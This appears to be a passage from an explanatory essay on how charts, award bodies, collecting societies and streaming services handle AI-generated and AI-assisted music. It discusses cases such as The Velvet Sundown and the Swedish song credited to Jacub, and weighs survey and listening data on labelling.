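Hypebot's opinion article *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026) criticises the new chart rules because they identify AI-generated recordings but ignore AI-assisted songwriting. Extending the rules to songwriting would be hard. Billboard uses Deezer's software to find AI-generated tracks in its charts, and the software can't detect whether a songwriter got the chorus from a model. Chart compilers could ask songwriters to declare their use of AI, but they would have no easy way to check the answers.

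Under rules the Recording Academy introduced in 2023, only humans can win Grammys, but a song with AI-generated parts can compete if the human contribution is meaningful and relevant to the award. The playwright could therefore enter her singing for a performance award more confidently than she could enter the song for a songwriting award, because the model wrote the tune. Assessing the human contribution by category works better than setting one threshold for a whole recording, since each award honours a particular kind of work.

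Collecting societies, which gather royalties for songwriters and publishers, need to know who wrote a song before they can pay anyone. In October 2025 the American societies ASCAP and BMI and the Canadian society SOCAN announced that they would register partly AI-generated songs but not wholly AI-generated ones. The French society Sacem was among the first organisations to try Deezer's detector, according to PPC Land. The detector could help Sacem identify suspicious recordings, but registration concerns the words and tune, which a model may have written even if humans performed them.

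### Training licences and imitated voices

The first of the majors' chart conditions concerns how a company trained its model, not who made the song. The three companies sued Suno and another music generator, Udio, in 2024 for training on their recordings without permission. By July 2026, Warner had settled with both and Universal had settled with Udio. A licence may mean that musicians get paid for the training, but a song generated from one prompt is equally AI-generated whether or not the system is licensed. A singer who wrote nearly all of her song could still fail the condition if one part came from an unlicensed tool.

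Imitating an artist's voice raises a separate problem of consent. Sony Music has sought the removal of more than 135,000 AI-generated songs that mimicked its artists, according to The Star's *Spotify rolls out badge to distinguish human artists from AI* (2026). An accurate "AI-generated" label wouldn't satisfy an artist whose complaint is that someone copied her voice without her agreement. Listeners might also take the label to mean that she had used AI on her own record.

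The dispute over the dance song "I Run", by the act Haven, centred on its vocal. The song spread quickly on TikTok in the autumn of 2025, and many listeners thought they were hearing the British singer Jorja Smith. One of the producers said he had sung the part himself and used Suno to change his voice. After record-industry bodies sent takedown notices, streaming services removed the song, and British and American chart compilers left it out of their charts. Haven then re-recorded it with a human singer, Kaitlin Aragon, and the new version entered the British chart.

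People evidently still wanted the song without the generated voice. That doesn't show that they were indifferent to AI, because the new version no longer had the voice they had heard about, and the publicity may also have attracted listeners. Listeners would have learned from voice credits on the first version that AI was involved, but the credits wouldn't have settled whether the voice was too close to Smith's.

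### The Velvet Sundown and a Swedish number one

The Velvet Sundown appeared on streaming services in June 2025 with two albums of soft rock. Its Spotify profile described a band with four named members. The members had no history of concerts or interviews, and their pictures looked AI-generated. Deezer used its new tag to warn listeners that AI might have created some of the tracks, but Spotify showed no such notice.

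A man calling himself Andrew Frelon then claimed to be the band's spokesman and told *Rolling Stone* that the band had used Suno. He soon admitted that he had no connection with the band and had been hoaxing journalists. On 5 July the band's official Spotify profile changed to describe it as a synthetic music project with human creative direction that made its music, voices and images with the help of AI. The description did not make clear who had written the songs.

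The band's monthly listeners on Spotify rose from around half a million at the end of June to more than a million in early July, and to about 1.4 million later that month. The increase doesn't prove that listeners don't care about AI authorship, although it is sometimes taken that way. Newspapers around the world were writing about the band, and anyone who played one song out of curiosity counted as a monthly listener. The figure also covers the previous 28 days, so in mid-July it still included people who had listened before the admission and never returned. To measure the effect of the disclosure, Spotify would have to track whether people who already played the band played it less once they knew.

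Under Spotify's 2026 rules, The Velvet Sundown would probably get an AI Persona badge because of its realistic pictures, and Spotify would no longer recommend its songs to most people. A similar new band would therefore find it harder to build an audience before anyone asked who was in it.

"Jag vet, du är inte min" ("I know, you are not mine"), a folk-pop ballad credited to Jacub, was the subject of a chart dispute in Sweden in January 2026. The song had millions of plays and had reached the top of Spotify's Swedish chart. Emanuel Karlsten, a journalist, looked for Jacub and found no concerts or ordinary public life. He found only a group of people connected with a music company. They said that AI had generated the voice and parts of the music, but that experienced songwriters had used it as a tool and controlled the process.

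The Swedish branch of IFPI kept the song off the country's official chart under a rule against mainly AI-generated music. If the songwriters' account is true, the song might have qualified under a rule like Australia's, which excludes only wholly generated tracks. Listeners had heard a singer with a man's name and had no reason to think he didn't exist. The chart decision corrected that impression for people who read the news, but the song stayed on Spotify, where a credit saying the voice was generated would have reached more of its audience.

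In the United States, "Walk My Walk" by the virtual artist Breaking Rust had topped Billboard's chart for country download sales in 2025. ArtistDirect points out that about a thousand sales were enough to appear on that chart, so the song's position is weak evidence of wide popularity. Jacub's millions of plays are better evidence that people will listen to a generated voice when nobody tells them it is generated.

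### What listeners ask for and what they play

The survey that Deezer commissioned from Ipsos in November 2025 covered 9,000 people in eight countries: the United States, Canada, Brazil, Britain, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. Besides the listening test, it asked for opinions about "100% AI-generated" music. Of those surveyed, 80% agreed that services should clearly label it, and 52% thought it didn't belong in the main charts beside human songs. Among streaming users, 73% wanted to know if a service was recommending it to them.

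Deezer has an interest in these results because it sells its detection software to other companies. Listeners also give up nothing by agreeing to a label. Support dropped to about half for excluding AI songs from charts, a more informative result because some people like those songs. The 2026 follow-up found as much support for labelling AI-assisted music, which suggests that listeners want broader labelling than YouTube Music's, which covers songs made primarily with AI.

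Data on listening look like a much stronger rejection of AI. Apple told its partners that fully AI-generated music makes up more than a third of monthly uploads but less than 0.5% of listening, as Alston reported. On Deezer it accounts for 1–3% of plays. If 85% of those are still fraudulent, as in 2025, real people account for only 15% of them, which gives:

1% × 0.15 = 0.15% and 3% × 0.15 = 0.45%

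Using different methods, Apple and Deezer both put AI music at under half a percent of listening. Labels can explain little of this low share. Apple hadn't shown listeners any AI labels when it published its figure, so labels can't have put them off. Deezer showed tags on AI songs but also removed those songs from its recommendations, so many listeners never had the chance to accept or refuse them.

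Uploads are also the wrong comparison, because most new songs by unknown human musicians get hardly any plays either. Listening is concentrated on established artists and older hits. A fairer test would compare AI-generated songs with human songs by equally unknown artists, uploaded in the same week and recommended equally often. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Barmack (2026), in *Apple Music's Big AI Test*, writes that the platforms are betting that the low share of listening may not last.

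The follow-up survey and Deezer's own data showed that many people also have AI-generated songs in their playlists without knowing it. They chose or accepted those songs without objecting to the sound. They may still object to the songs being AI-generated, but they can't act on that until they notice a label.

YouTube could soon provide better evidence than polls. ROMBO Magazine reports that YouTube is developing a filter that would let listeners remove AI music altogether. Listeners who turn it on would give up songs they might have enjoyed, a sacrifice they don't make when they tell a pollster that labels are a good idea. YouTube would need to publish how many people were offered the filter as well as how many used it, because even listeners who hate AI music would make little use of a setting that was hard to find.
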